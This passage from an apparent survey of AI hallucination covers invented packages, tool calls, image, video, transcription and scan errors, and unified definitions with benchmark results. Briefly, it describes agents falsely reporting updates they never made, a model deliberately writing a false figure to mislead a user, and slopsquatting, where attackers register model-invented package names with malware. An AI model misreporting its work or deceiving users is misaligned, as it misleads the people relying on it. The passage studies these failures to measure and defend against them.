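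A real function can also receive the wrong arguments. Its signature specifies how many arguments it takes, in what order and of what type. Suppose a program has this function, where both arguments are whole numbers:

`set_staff(plant_number, staff)`

The call `set_staff(city="Porto", staff=110)` uses a parameter that doesn't exist, and Python rejects it when the line runs. The call `set_staff(110, 2)` passes every check of names and types, but it gives plant 110 a staff of 2 instead of giving plant 2 a staff of 110. JavaScript, unlike Python, ignores surplus arguments, so an invented third argument would have no effect and produce no error message. Tests that compare the program's behaviour with the intended result can find such errors if they cover the relevant case.

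### Invented packages

Programs often depend on packages, bundles of code that developers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone may register an unused name, so a model's false claim that a package exists can become dangerous. "Slopsquatting" means registering a malicious package under a name that models tend to invent. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits the term to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

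Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes an early experiment by Bar Lanyado that showed that the risk was real. Lanyado asked several models 2,500 programming questions and found that some repeatedly recommended "huggingface-cli", where the correct name is "huggingface[cli]". He then registered a harmless package under the invented name, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months.

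In the main study, *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) attribute invented packages to "fact-conflicting errors". They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same programming questions to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the package names against the live registries in November.

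| Model | Invented, of packages named | Answers with an invented package | Refusals or no usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.5% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate by the first measure and the lowest by the second, mainly because it often supplied no code. DeepSeek, the only open-weight model in the group, did about as well as the others, but small open models invent far more names. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found an average rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models. Retrieval, which gives the model relevant material to consult, lowered this to 11.5%.

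Counts of invented packages can wrongly include valid names. For example, a Python program loads the OpenCV image library with `import cv2`, but the package to install is "opencv-python". Churilov's earlier versions counted many such import names as inventions. Removing these and other false alarms lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. In the study of defences, counting modules that come with Python itself as invented packages would have raised the average from 24.7% to 32.3%.

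### What a registry can't confirm

A name that exists may still be the wrong one. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that a recent paper had listed as invented and found all four on PyPI. One was "tabula", which a model may recommend for extracting tables from PDFs. That package formats text tables and was last released in 2012, while the PDF tool is "tabula-py". *PackMonitor* (2026) defines package hallucination to include names from the wrong programming ecosystem. It monitors package names as the model writes to keep out invented ones, but a list of real names would still contain "tabula".

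Whether a package exists can also change over time. Once an attacker registers an invented name, it will pass a simple lookup even though it is now at its most dangerous. Churilov therefore judged each name by whether the package existed when the model wrote it. Of the 2,282 names that did not exist at that time, 25 had owners about six months later, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Some owners may be researchers protecting a name from attackers. The models also recommended at least 23 other names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' products.

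In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) first translate import names into package names, then combine the lookup with a classifier that uses ten features of the name and its registry entry. This can flag a suspicious package, but only the user's purpose determines whether "tabula" or "tabula-py" is right. In their results, models invented packages in up to 10% of routine tasks and in 40% to 73% of prompts written as bait, so the rate depends heavily on the questions.

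### Calls to tools

An AI agent is a model that acts through other software by calling tools, such as a function that searches a database or sends an e-mail. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes choosing a nonexistent or irrelevant tool from calling a tool with undefined parameters or ungrounded values.

Suppose an agent has one tool, `get_staff(plant_id)`, and a user asks about Porto, whose identifier is P2. These examples apply the published categories to Corvo:

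| Call | Fault | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| `get_manager("P2")` | the tool doesn't exist | compare with the list of tools |
| `get_staff(city="Porto")` | the parameter doesn't exist | compare with the tool's schema |
| `get_staff("P7")` | the identifier doesn't exist | look it up in Plant |
| `get_staff("P1")` | the identifier belongs to Lisbon | compare with the user's request |

*Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work with business software, defines parameter hallucination as presenting an invented value as true when neither the user's input nor the record of the agent's work supports it. If the agent had already looked up Lisbon, it could have taken P1 from that lookup, so the last call would be a mistake but not necessarily a hallucination. *Agent-Diff* also covers false reports, such as telling the user that Porto's record has been updated when the agent never made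 the call. Such a report is an ordinary false claim, like a faulty restatement of a tool's results, and a checker can compare it with the log.

An invented identifier is most harmful when the tool accepts it. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes an agent that answered questions about a factory. When asked about defects at a bonding station, the agent made up a plausible identifier, and its query returned no rows. It concluded that no failures had been recorded and reported that quality was excellent. In a controlled test with 72 calls to tools that accepted any text, 43% of the identifiers were invented.

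A tool can prevent this error by returning "no such station" for an unknown identifier and an empty result only for real stations without defects. It could also accept only identifiers from a fixed list, but the model could still choose the wrong station from that list, as with constrained decoding.

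## Images, sound and scientific data

Researchers use "hallucination" both for faults in a model's description of an image and for faults in an image it generates. If a user supplies a photograph of Corvo's Porto plant and the model's caption mentions a chimney that isn't there, the photograph is the source and the caption is ordinary text. If the user asks for a picture of the plant, the prompt is the source and the output contains no sentences to check. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) applies faithfulness and factuality to both cases. For example, a caption that calls apples peaches is unfaithful to the image, and a picture of pears is unfaithful to a prompt that asks for peaches.

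### Objects that are not in the picture

Object hallucination occurs when a caption names something the image does not show. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* calls it intrinsic if the object is wrong or definitely absent, and extrinsic if nobody can tell from the image whether the object exists. If a photograph shows the Porto plant's gate and an empty road, a caption that mentions a lorry on the road would contain an intrinsic hallucination, and one that mentions a machine inside the building would contain an extrinsic one.

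Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced the first widely used measure, CHAIR, which consists of two ratios:

`CHAIRi = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned`

`CHAIRs = captions with a hallucinated object / all captions`

In one example, a system wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but there was no bench. One of the three objects mentioned is invented, so CHAIRi is 0.33. CIDEr, a standard measure of overlap with human captions, gave this caption 0.87 and a correct one without the bench only 0.54. Between 7.4% and 17.7% of the captions from systems of the time contained a hallucinated object. CHAIR recognises only 80 kinds of object, and chimneys are not among them, so it would miss the invented chimney.

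CHAIR scores also depend heavily on how the user words the request. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked the LLaVA model for a "short caption" and then for a "brief description". The share of captions with a hallucinated object rose from 32.7% to 62.7%, while the captions became about 40% longer. Their alternative, POPE, uses yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the questions are about objects in the image. The rest are about absent objects, chosen at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from those that most often appear alongside the objects in the image. In the random version, the mPLUG-Owl model answered "yes" to 96% of the questions and got 53% right, barely better than the 50% it would have got by always answering "yes".

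POPE tests whether a model agrees that a named object is present, not whether it would invent one unprompted. It also makes a closed-world assumption: if annotators did not label one of the 80 objects in an image, it counts as absent. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel all 500 images. Of the questions with the answer "yes", 9.3% had the wrong label and 13.8% were ambiguous. Errors were rarer among the "no" answers (1.7%), where annotators had overlooked things like people in the background. With the corrected labels, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth of 17 models. Many models answered more than 90% of questions correctly for both present and absent objects, so even the corrected test can no longer distinguish good models well.

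### Harder tests, and pictures nobody supplied

Newer benchmarks also test attributes, relations and counts. According to *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026), some researchers now treat any inaccuracy about an image as a hallucination.

Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench*, edit real photographs to defy expectations. For example, they remove the wheels from a skateboard and ask models what the wheels are made of, or give a squirrel spiky quills. They also ask models what has changed between two versions of a scene and have them count crowded objects. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, an open-weight model, scored 65.3 out of 100 overall. Asking models to reason in writing usually helped with the altered attributes but made counting worse. The four-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL dropped from 66.7% to 46.6% on counting.

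Zhou and colleagues count every wrong answer as a hallucination, which seems too broad. A model that sees 17 cranes instead of 18 has misread the picture, whereas one that describes wheels missing from a pictured skateboard has probably relied on what skateboards usually look like. Liu and colleagues point out that an earlier benchmark, HallusionBench, makes this distinction, using "language hallucination" when expectations override the picture and "visual illusion" when perception fails.

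Tests with several images are also hard. On the *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026), 29 models averaged 36.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 64.4%, ahead of GPT-5 with 63.1%. Both models now have successors.

Models also describe images they never received. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from questions in 20 categories. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When asked for diagnoses from missing medical images, Gemini 3 Pro reported diseases more often than it reported a normal result or declined to diagnose.

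Asadi and colleagues reserve "hallucination" for invented details about a real input, and use "mirage" for cases where a model describes an image it never received. The separate name is useful because software can prevent mirages by checking that a file arrived. But the earlier definitions also cover them, since every visual detail lacks a source and the description falsely implies that the model has seen a picture.

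Mirages also cast doubt on image benchmarks. Across six of them, four leading models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy when the researchers withheld the images. A small text-only model, trained on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, beat the leading models and the average radiologist on questions it hadn't seen. A high score doesn't show that a model used the images, so developers of hallucination benchmarks should also run their tests without them.

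### What a generated picture claims

Unlike most sentences, a picture can be true or false only in combination with a caption, a request or a purpose. A generated image of a factory with three chimneys is false as a picture of a Porto plant that has two, but neither true nor false as decoration for a brochure.

Most evaluations avoid this difficulty by taking the claims from the prompt. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, do so in four steps:

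1. A language model splits the prompt into elements and writes questions about each. For "A wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean", it might ask whether the dog is wet or dry.
2. A second model answers the questions from the prompt alone, and software drops those on which the two models disagree.
3. A model that can process images answers the remaining questions from the picture.
4. The score is the share of these answers that match the expected ones.

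TIFA's correlation with human judgements was 0.60, while that of CLIPScore, which compares numerical representations of the prompt and the picture, was 0.33. *DreamSync* (2023) explains that a successor to TIFA, the Davidsonian Scene Graph, requires questions to be atomic, distinct, unambiguous and valid. Researchers still use the approach, and *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports scores from a version called Soft-TIFA.

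Hu and colleagues adapted TIFA from question-answering checks for summaries, treating the prompt as a summary of the picture. A summary may leave things out, so TIFA's questions cover only what the prompt mentions. Kasaei and Rohban (2025), in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, would reserve "hallucination" for details the model adds that the prompt doesn't mention, and call a failure to draw what the prompt requests "misalignment". Their examples of hallucination include oranges in a requested bowl of apples, a doctor who is always male, and a man and a dog always joined by a leash.

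Their definition works better for objects than for attributes. The model could have left out the oranges, but it can hardly draw a doctor without choosing some clothes and a background. Under their formal rule, any attribute that the prompt doesn't imply is a hallucination, so every picture of a doctor would contain dozens. The examples are convincing because they describe what a model "always" draws. A thousand male doctors in a row reveal a bias in the set of pictures, but drawing a male doctor in any one of them is a reasonable choice.

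A checker can find additions by asking questions that do not come from the prompt. *Distill the Correction* uses four fixed yes-or-no questions to detect unrequested visual styles. A checker can also compare the image with a source that gives more detail than the prompt. *VIGIL* (2026) covers advertising pictures that must preserve a product from a reference photograph, with 1,269 examples generated by Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. If the photograph shows a bottle with a blue cap, a red cap contradicts the source even if the prompt doesn't mention caps.

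### The viaduct with two tracks

OpenAI's video generator Sora produced a video of a steam train on the Glenfinnan Viaduct in Scotland. The real viaduct has one track, but the one in the video has two. The train runs on the right, although British trains keep left, and its engine has a second chimney. The carriages differ in length, and one of them bends as it rounds the curve.

Suppose the prompt was "a steam train crossing the Glenfinnan Viaduct". Questions in the style of TIFA would ask whether there is a train, whether steam powers it and whether it is on a viaduct. The video would pass all three. The faults appear only when a checker uses other references:

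| Fault | Conflict with the prompt's words | Conflict with the real place or train | Conflict with physics or earlier frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second track | no | yes | no |
| Train on the right | no | yes | no |
| Second chimney | no | yes, if it is meant to be the real train, the Jacobite | no |
| Carriages of different lengths | no | yes, on the same condition | only if a carriage changes length |
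| Bending carriage | no | yes | yes |

Arguably, the prompt implies a single track because it names a real viaduct. The same choice about background knowledge arises with summaries. If the user had asked for "a viaduct in the Highlands", the second track would not conflict with anything. The first two faults are connected, because a train can run on the wrong side only if there are two tracks. Counting them as one error seems fairer, as with the six cells of the invented Madrid row.

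The question method can be extended to catch these faults, although this extension comes from the text definitions, not from a published benchmark. A checker could write questions from a photograph of the real viaduct, such as "How many tracks are there?" It could also ask the same question about several frames. If the third carriage is as long as the second in one frame and half as long in another, the video is probably inconsistent, and the checker can detect this without knowing anything about the real scene. The comparison has to allow for perspective and for real changes, such as the train's movement.

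Even imaginary scenes can be checked against physics. In an example from Chen and colleagues' survey, a generated laser beam incorrectly passes through glass without refracting.

### Samples outside the training distribution

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, define hallucination for such models without mentioning prompts or truth:

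`H = {x : q(x) < ε}`

Here q(x) is the probability density of an output x in the real data, and ε is zero or extremely small. A hallucination is a sample that the process behind the training data would almost never produce.

One toy example uses small black-and-white images with three columns. The first column may contain a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon, each with a probability of one half. No training image contained the same shape twice, but about 5% of the images the trained model generated did.

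The researchers attribute this to mode interpolation. A mode is a region where data cluster. The model learns the direction in which to adjust a noisy sample to bring it closer to real data. Between two modes the correct direction changes abruptly, but the network learns a smoother version, so some samples end up in the gap. In a simpler test, the training data were numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3, and the model sometimes generated numbers in between. These were rarer with more training data or a wider gap, and they disappeared when the researchers used the exact directions instead of the learned ones. With the shapes, the interpolation happens in the model's internal representation, where an image with two squares lies between one with a square at the top and one with a square at the bottom.

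A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands produced hands with missing or extra fingers. Aithal and colleagues suggest that mode interpolation may explain the same fault in commercial generators.

Their detector uses the fact that a diffusion model predicts the finished picture at every step. For sound samples the prediction soon settles, while for hallucinated ones it keeps changing:

`Hal(x) = average over steps t of (predicted picture at t − mean prediction)²`

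On the shapes, a cut-off on this score removed 95% of the hallucinated images and kept 95% of the good ones. Only about 5% of the images were hallucinated, so roughly half of those removed would have been good. On the hands, it removed 80% of the hallucinated images and kept 81% of the good ones.

Later tests of the detector gave conflicting results. Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance*, discarded the 10% of images with the highest scores. This removed 17.6% of the hallucinations on the same kind of shapes and 9.2% on hands. Discarding images at random would remove about 10%. The fixed 10% limit makes the test harsh if faults are common, since even a perfect detector could remove only a fifth of them if half the images were faulty, but it doesn't explain why the detector did no better than chance on hands.

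*Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues, 2026) found the detector highly effective on 128 generated hands. An estimate of how many independent ways the model could vary a picture worked even better. The estimate was higher for faulty hands, perhaps because the number of fingers had become one of the things that could vary.

People had to label the hands in these experiments, because nobody can calculate q(x) for photographs. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes reliable measurement in natural images as an open problem.

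### Unlikely is not the same as false

The statistical definition can disagree with definitions based on truth in both directions:

| | Typical of the data | Outside its range |
|---|---|---|
| True or valid | a hand with five fingers | an accurate picture of someone born with six |
| False or invalid | 130 staff at the Porto plant | −20 staff at the Porto plant |

New combinations can also be desirable. Triaridis and colleagues note that an image generated by interpolating between two photographed hands may have a skin tone found in no training image, which is valid and adds variety. Mixing finger positions, however, may add a finger. Aithal's definition allows the new skin tone because it refers to the real distribution, not the training images. But developers have only the training images, so someone has to decide which kinds of novelty are faults.

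The definition suits synthetic tables, which are supposed to resemble real data without reproducing it. Zhao, Raheem and colleagues count the synthetic census rows whose pair of education values never occurs in the real table, which comes close to counting hallucinations under this definition. The rule that each shape appears at most once also resembles a unique key in a database. But the definition is useless for checking a table of facts about Corvo, because a wrong headcount usually looks ordinary.

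### Words nobody spoke

Speech recognition software can transcribe words not in the recording. For example, if a doctor pauses while dictating a note, the transcript might name a drug the doctor never mentioned. The Structured Output Benchmark's audio records can't reveal this fault, because the models receive finished transcripts.

The usual measure of transcription quality is the word error rate:

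`WER = (substituted + deleted + inserted words) / words spoken`

Suppose someone reads aloud "Its Porto plant opened in 2021 and employs 110", and transcription software writes "130" instead of "110". If each number counts as one word, one of the nine words is wrong, so the word error rate is 11%. If the software gets all nine words right but adds "Ana Reis manages it", the rate is 44%. The rate is also 44% if the software mishears four words and invents nothing. A checker therefore has to examine long insertions separately to find hallucinations, especially insertions during silences.

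Faithfulness applies to speech transcription almost unchanged. A recording contains everything its transcript should report, so it is safe to make a closed-world assumption and treat any added sentence as contradicting the source. Factuality is the wrong test because a transcript should preserve the speaker's mistakes.

### Structures that are not in the patient

A medical scanner records measurements from which software reconstructs an image. If the scan is fast or uses little radiation, the measurements may fit many images. In simplified form:

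`y = Ax`

Here x is the true image, A describes how the scanner measures it and y is the resulting measurement. If the scanner cannot detect some pattern z, so that Az = 0, then x and x + z produce the same measurement. Corvo's total has the same limitation, since a total of 350 for two plants fits both 240 + 110 and 200 + 150.

Software trained on earlier scans fills gaps in the measurements with whatever is typical. It may therefore add a blood vessel that the patient lacks but most people have, or remove a small tumour because most people have none. The image can match the measurements perfectly and still be wrong about the patient. A checker can use the measurements to detect a structure that contradicts them, which is called an intrinsic hallucination. Detecting a false structure that is consistent with the measurements requires another reference, such as a slower and more complete scan.

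Generating several reconstructions from the same measurements would help locate doubtful areas, much as repeated answers reveal confabulations, but it would miss a structure that the software adds every time. Sobieski and colleagues hope their method will make medical images more anatomically consistent, but an anatomically normal image can still be wrong about a particular patient.

### Proteins that nature never made

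Protein designers use "hallucination" for a useful method, much as Baker and Kanade did for enlarged faces. They start with a random chain of amino acids, have a neural network predict its shape, then alter the chain and keep the changes that make the predicted shape more definite. The result may resemble no natural protein, which is often the aim. If natural proteins are the reference data, a successful design could be a hallucination by Aithal's definition. The chain may not fold as predicted, which a laboratory can test. The Nobel committee avoided the word when it honoured David Baker's work on protein design, referring instead to "imaginative protein creation".

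### What each output can be checked against

| Output | Faithfulness to a source | Truth about the world | Self-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about an image | compare with the image | look up claims that go beyond it | as in other text |
| Generated picture | the prompt leaves most details open | only if it depicts something real | impossible shapes or shadows |
| Generated video | as for pictures | as for pictures | compare frames |
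| Transcript | compare with the recording | irrelevant | unhelpful, since speakers contradict themselves |
| Reconstructed scan | the measurements may fit many images | the patient's body, often known only through other scans | weak evidence |
| Designed protein | compare with the design goal | laboratory test | not applicable |

Comparing repeated outputs to detect guessing makes sense for transcripts and scans, because each has one correct answer. Generated pictures can vary without any guessing, because a prompt for a picture of a doctor has many good answers. Ten identical doctors may be evidence of the bias that Kasaei and Rohban describe.

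## Attempts at a single definition

Most of the definitions so far differ in what they compare the output with: a source, the world, the output's other claims or the user's request. Liu and colleagues propose a single definition that lets evaluators choose the comparison but requires them to state their choice. They posted the proposal in December 2025 and revised it in June 2026.

In their opening example, a user supplies a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call the reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on factual questions might not, because the reply is true.

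### A reference world and a truth function

The definition has four parts:

- The reference world, W, contains the possible states of affairs, the history of the interaction, and rules about which combinations of the two can occur. It can be a document, a database, a web page or a game.
- The view, V, is the part of that world that the model can see.
- The conflict policy, P, determines which information wins when sources disagree. One policy might be that a document overrides the model's memory.
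- The truth function, T, labels each claim true, false or unknown.

If x is the request, y is the output and C(y) is the set of claims in y that the user can observe, then:

`y hallucinates if and only if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y)`

The reply about Holmes is false under a policy that puts the passage first and true under one that puts the real world first.

The parts of the definition are not fully consistent. Liu and colleagues define the conflict policy as a way to reconcile information within the view. But when a model answers from memory, they treat the view as empty and still apply a policy that real-world facts override the model's memory.

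### An earnings summary and a missing button

In one of their examples, an article reports that an invented company, TechCorp, had quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion, below the $2.3 billion analysts had expected. Its chief executive, Jane Smith, blamed supply problems in Southeast Asia. A model's summary gives the right revenue but adds that TechCorp exceeded expectations and that Smith praised its strong performance. The article is the reference world, the model sees all of it, and no other source may override it. The two added claims are false in that world, so the summary is a hallucination.

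The claim about praise is less clear-cut than the one about expectations. Smith could have blamed suppliers for the shortfall and still praised the company. Liu and colleagues can call the claim false because they stipulate that the article describes the events completely. This closed-world assumption makes every unsupported addition false. Without it, the truth of the claim would arguably be unknown, and the claim wouldn't count as a hallucination.

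In another example, a user tells an agent to click the "Submit" button on a payment form whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent issues a command to click a button with the identifier "submit-btn". The reference world is the page's code, and under the policy, the user's instruction can't override it. The command presupposes that the button exists, which is false, even though a command isn't itself a statement. The instruction contained the same mistake, so the agent may have trusted the user instead of reading the page.

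### Worlds built for testing

An earlier abstract by Liu and colleagues only outlined plans for benchmarks based on this definition. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, then built one from worlds whose complete state a program can record. It has three settings:

- Gridworlds are small maps with objects, doors, fire and rising water. There are 33 levels and 839 questions. The model receives a list of objects, a map drawn in text characters, or both together with earlier observations. Some levels contain false notices, and the policy is to trust what the agent observes.
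- Chess has seven types of question, each with 50 positions. The researchers start from real puzzles and play 14 random legal moves, so that the model can't rely on familiar games. A chess program computes the answers.
- Terminal sessions are logs of an agent working on 110 software tasks on a Linux computer. The model reads up to 60,000 characters of a log and answers questions about files and commands, of which there are 529.

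Perceptual questions cover what the model can currently see, memory questions cover earlier observations, and causal questions cover the results of actions. Compound questions combine these skills. Uncertainty questions, which the chess test leaves out, test whether the model recognises that the evidence is insufficient.

In the gridworlds and chess, the correct answers follow from the state of the world. The terminal test depends more on human or model judgement, because GPT-5.4 wrote the questions and expected answers from records of the files. It also rated whether each question was answerable, and the researchers kept those with its top rating. The answer key could therefore contain GPT-5.4's mistakes.

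The table gives the percentage of wrong answers for seven of the models. "Thinking" means that the model reasoned at length before answering.

| Model | Gridworlds | Chess | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, thinking | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.9 |
| o3 | 6.8 | 2.0 | 10.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking | 6.4 | 24.7 | 15.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, thinking | 7.7 | 19.8 | 17.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9.3 | 44.5 | 56.5 |
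| GPT-4o | 12.6 | 62.9 | 38.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.1 | 62.9 | 51.8 |

All of these models now have successors. The terminal comparison also favours the thinking models, which could write up to 16,384 tokens, while the others could write only 256. Liu and colleagues accept that the measured gap is an upper bound on the difference in ability.

The best models rarely made perceptual errors. In the gridworlds, GPT-5.5 got 0.4% of the perceptual questions wrong, but 25.3% of the causal ones. However, every causal level used the format that includes earlier observations, so the results don't show how much of the difficulty came from predicting outcomes and how much from reading the format. GPT-5.5 almost always recognised insufficient evidence in the gridworlds (0.1% wrong), but it got 23.1% of the uncertainty questions wrong in the terminal test.

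More reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate on causal gridworld questions from 19.7% to 24.0%, but it steadily improved the model's accuracy in the terminal test, from 79.2% to 86.2%. In chess, reasoning cut GPT-5.5's error rate from 48.3% to 0.3%.

Liu and colleagues conclude that models consistently trust written notices over their own observations, but the evidence is weaker than that claim. In one level of the test, an accurate notice explains a mechanism, so trusting it should have helped. Claude Opus 4.6 instead got 42.0% of the questions wrong with the notice and 28.4% without it. Across all 15 model versions tested, the notice lowered the error rate for eight, raised it for five and made no difference for two.

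In a further experiment, models answered questions during a simulated walk through the gridworlds, with each move and observation added to the conversation. GPT-5.5 got 27.4% wrong, compared with 40.7% when it saw the same states without that context. Five of the 12 models improved significantly and none got significantly worse. Another model had chosen all the moves, so the experiment measured the effect of how the information was presented, not whether models do better when they act on their own decisions.

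HalluWorld reports its error rates as hallucination rates. In one chess question, the model must count the white pieces that would lose their last defender after two given moves. A wrong count is a false claim about the board, so it satisfies the formula, but it may be an ordinary reasoning error. Counting every error as a hallucination fits poorly with the original proposal, in which Liu and colleagues write that they don't call every wrong answer a hallucination.

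### The faulty Corvo tables

To apply the definition to Corvo, we can use the company's text and the three rules in the request as the reference world, without assuming that the text is complete. If the text conflicts with the model's memory, the text takes priority.

The figure of 130 staff in Porto is then false, which is enough to make the whole output a hallucination. The Madrid row's company_id, C9, also falsely implies that the Company table contains a row with that key. The claim that Ana Reis manages the Lisbon plant is unknown, so it doesn't count, although the model had no basis for the name.

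An evaluator who wants to count the name Ana Reis as a hallucination could declare the text complete, but this would imply that the Lisbon plant has no manager. It is better to reword the claim as "the text names Ana Reis as the manager", which is false. This rewording returns to the definition based on faithfulness.

Liu and colleagues suggest databases as future test worlds, and using one would change the result again. Suppose a tester invents a full Corvo database with a manager for each plant, then writes a text that leaves the managers out. The names are now in the reference world but not in the model's view, so "Ana Reis" would be false unless it happened to be the right name.

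The verdict on the Madrid row depends on both the reference and the claim that the evaluator extracts:

| Reference | "Corvo has a plant in Madrid" | "Some company has a Madrid plant that opened in 2015" |
|---|---|---|
| The Corvo text, not assumed complete | unknown | unknown |
| The Corvo text as a complete list of Corvo's plants | false | unknown |
| A complete register of Madrid plants, with none owned by Corvo and none opened in 2015 | false | false |

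A literal reading of the row yields only the claim in the last column, because the row's owner is C9 and Corvo is C1. But the user asked for Corvo's plants, so an evaluator could reasonably extract the other claim too. The broken reference to C9 is a separate fault under either reading.

### What the formula misses and what it overcounts

Other definitions cover unsupported claims more directly. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a 2026 survey, also offers a unified definition: an output is a hallucination if its probability, given the input and external knowledge, falls below a threshold. This definition could cover the Ana Reis example, but somebody would have to estimate the probability and choose the threshold. The definition in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) would cover the example if nothing in the model's training data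 supports the claim.

The reference-world formula does not directly cover omissions. If the model leaves out the Porto row, every remaining cell can still be true, so an evaluator can catch the omission only by treating the table as a claim to list all of Corvo's plants. The formula also does not cover true but irrelevant content, which seems right, because Liu and colleagues classify ignoring the user's goal as an instruction-following error.

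The formula also misses some contradictions. Suppose one row of a table lists 90 staff at a Madrid plant, another row lists 95, and the reference contains nothing about Madrid. Each claim is unknown, although they can't both be true. Because the formula tests claims one at a time, the evaluator would have to add the combined claim that the plant has both 90 and 95 staff to catch the contradiction.

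In other cases the formula is too strict. It classifies a table with one wrong cell in a million the same way as an entirely invented table. If a model has a 99.9% chance of getting each cell right, independently of the others, a table of 15 cells would have no false cells 98.5% of the time, but a table of 1,000 cells only 37% of the time.

Kalai and colleagues likewise suggest counting an output as an error if it contains at least one plausible falsehood. In *HalluScore* (2026), a more lenient question-answering benchmark, annotators label an otherwise acceptable answer with some inaccuracies "no hallucination" and mark the faulty words. For tables, the share of false cells is more informative than either yes-or-no label.

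The evaluator decides how to split an output into claims. According to *CREDENCE* (2026), earlier research found that the best claim size depends on the system that checks the claims. A table's grid determines much of the split, but the evaluator must still decide which claims a row implies. Liu and colleagues reply that any evaluation of free text requires such choices, and that they aim to make evaluators state them.

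Hedged claims are also difficult. The framework excludes "probably 130" but covers claims that state a numerical probability, such as "there is a 70% chance that Porto has 130 staff". Even these are hard to judge, because if the true figure is 110, 70% may still have been a reasonable estimate from the evidence available.

### Beliefs and outputs

Liu and colleagues describe hallucination as inaccurate internal modelling of the world, but their formula tests only what the user can observe. If a model has the correct figure for Porto but writes 130 to mislead the user, the false output is a hallucination under the formula but not under the description, because the model's internal picture is accurate.

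The same conflict arises when a model is uncertain but has learned to answer confidently. Liu and colleagues call this an incentive error rather than a hallucination, but the formula counts it as a hallucination whenever the answer is false. Conversely, a model that guesses the correct figure of 110 passes the test even if it has no information about Porto.

They acknowledge part of this problem, writing that a model with an excellent internal picture can still hallucinate by being overconfident, and that a model with a poor one can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. The formula is more useful than the description for checking a table, because a checker can't see what the model believes. But the formula doesn't identify the cause of an error, and it groups persistent falsehoods with random ones, a practice that *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) criticises.

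### Replies to critics

Liu and colleagues respond to researchers who see hallucination mainly as a problem of calibration, in which models guess when they should abstain. They change the web-page example so that the form does have a "Submit" button, but the button is missing from the agent's internal picture of the page. A well-calibrated agent might reply that it isn't sure how to complete the task, in which case it would make no false claim but would still fail the task.

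This shows that calibration isn't enough to make an agent competent. But it also supports much of the critics' case, because an agent that abstains doesn't hallucinate by Liu and colleagues' own definition. Its failure to complete the task is a different problem.

Another objection is that summaries, factual questions and agents need different remedies, so a shared definition has little practical value. Liu and colleagues reply that a common structure helps explain why a remedy works in one setting and not another. Retrieval helps with factual questions because it adds documents to the model's view, but helps much less when the answer depends on the state of a running program. They also argue that the framework explains how a model can become more faithful in summaries but less accurate about the world, because the two tests use different reference worlds.

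The distinction between faithfulness and factuality already explains that last case. The framework is useful in practice mainly as a checklist that makes evaluators state their reference, the model's view, the conflict policy and the claims. It doesn't produce a single quantity that carries over between tasks. In HalluWorld, Kimi K2.6 got 9.3% of the gridworld questions wrong but 56.5% of the terminal questions, so one overall hallucination rate would do little to predict its performance on a new task.

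### What the inevitability theorem proves

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use a stricter formal definition. They assume that every input s has exactly one correct output, f(s). If hᵢ is the model after i training examples, the model hallucinates with respect to f when:

`for every i, there is an input s such that hᵢ(s) ≠ f(s)`

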